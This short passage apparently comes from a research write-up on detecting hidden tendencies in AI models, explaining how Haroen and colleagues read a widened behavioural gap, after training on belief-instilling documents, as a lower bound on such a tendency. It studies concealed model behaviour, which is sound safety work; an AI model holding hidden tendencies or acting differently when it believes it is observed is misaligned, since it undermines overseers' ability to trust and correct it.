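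Haroen and colleagues treat the widened gap as a lower limit on the strength of the hidden tendency. If the gap doesn't widen, the model may have no hidden tendency, or the documents may not have instilled the intended belief.
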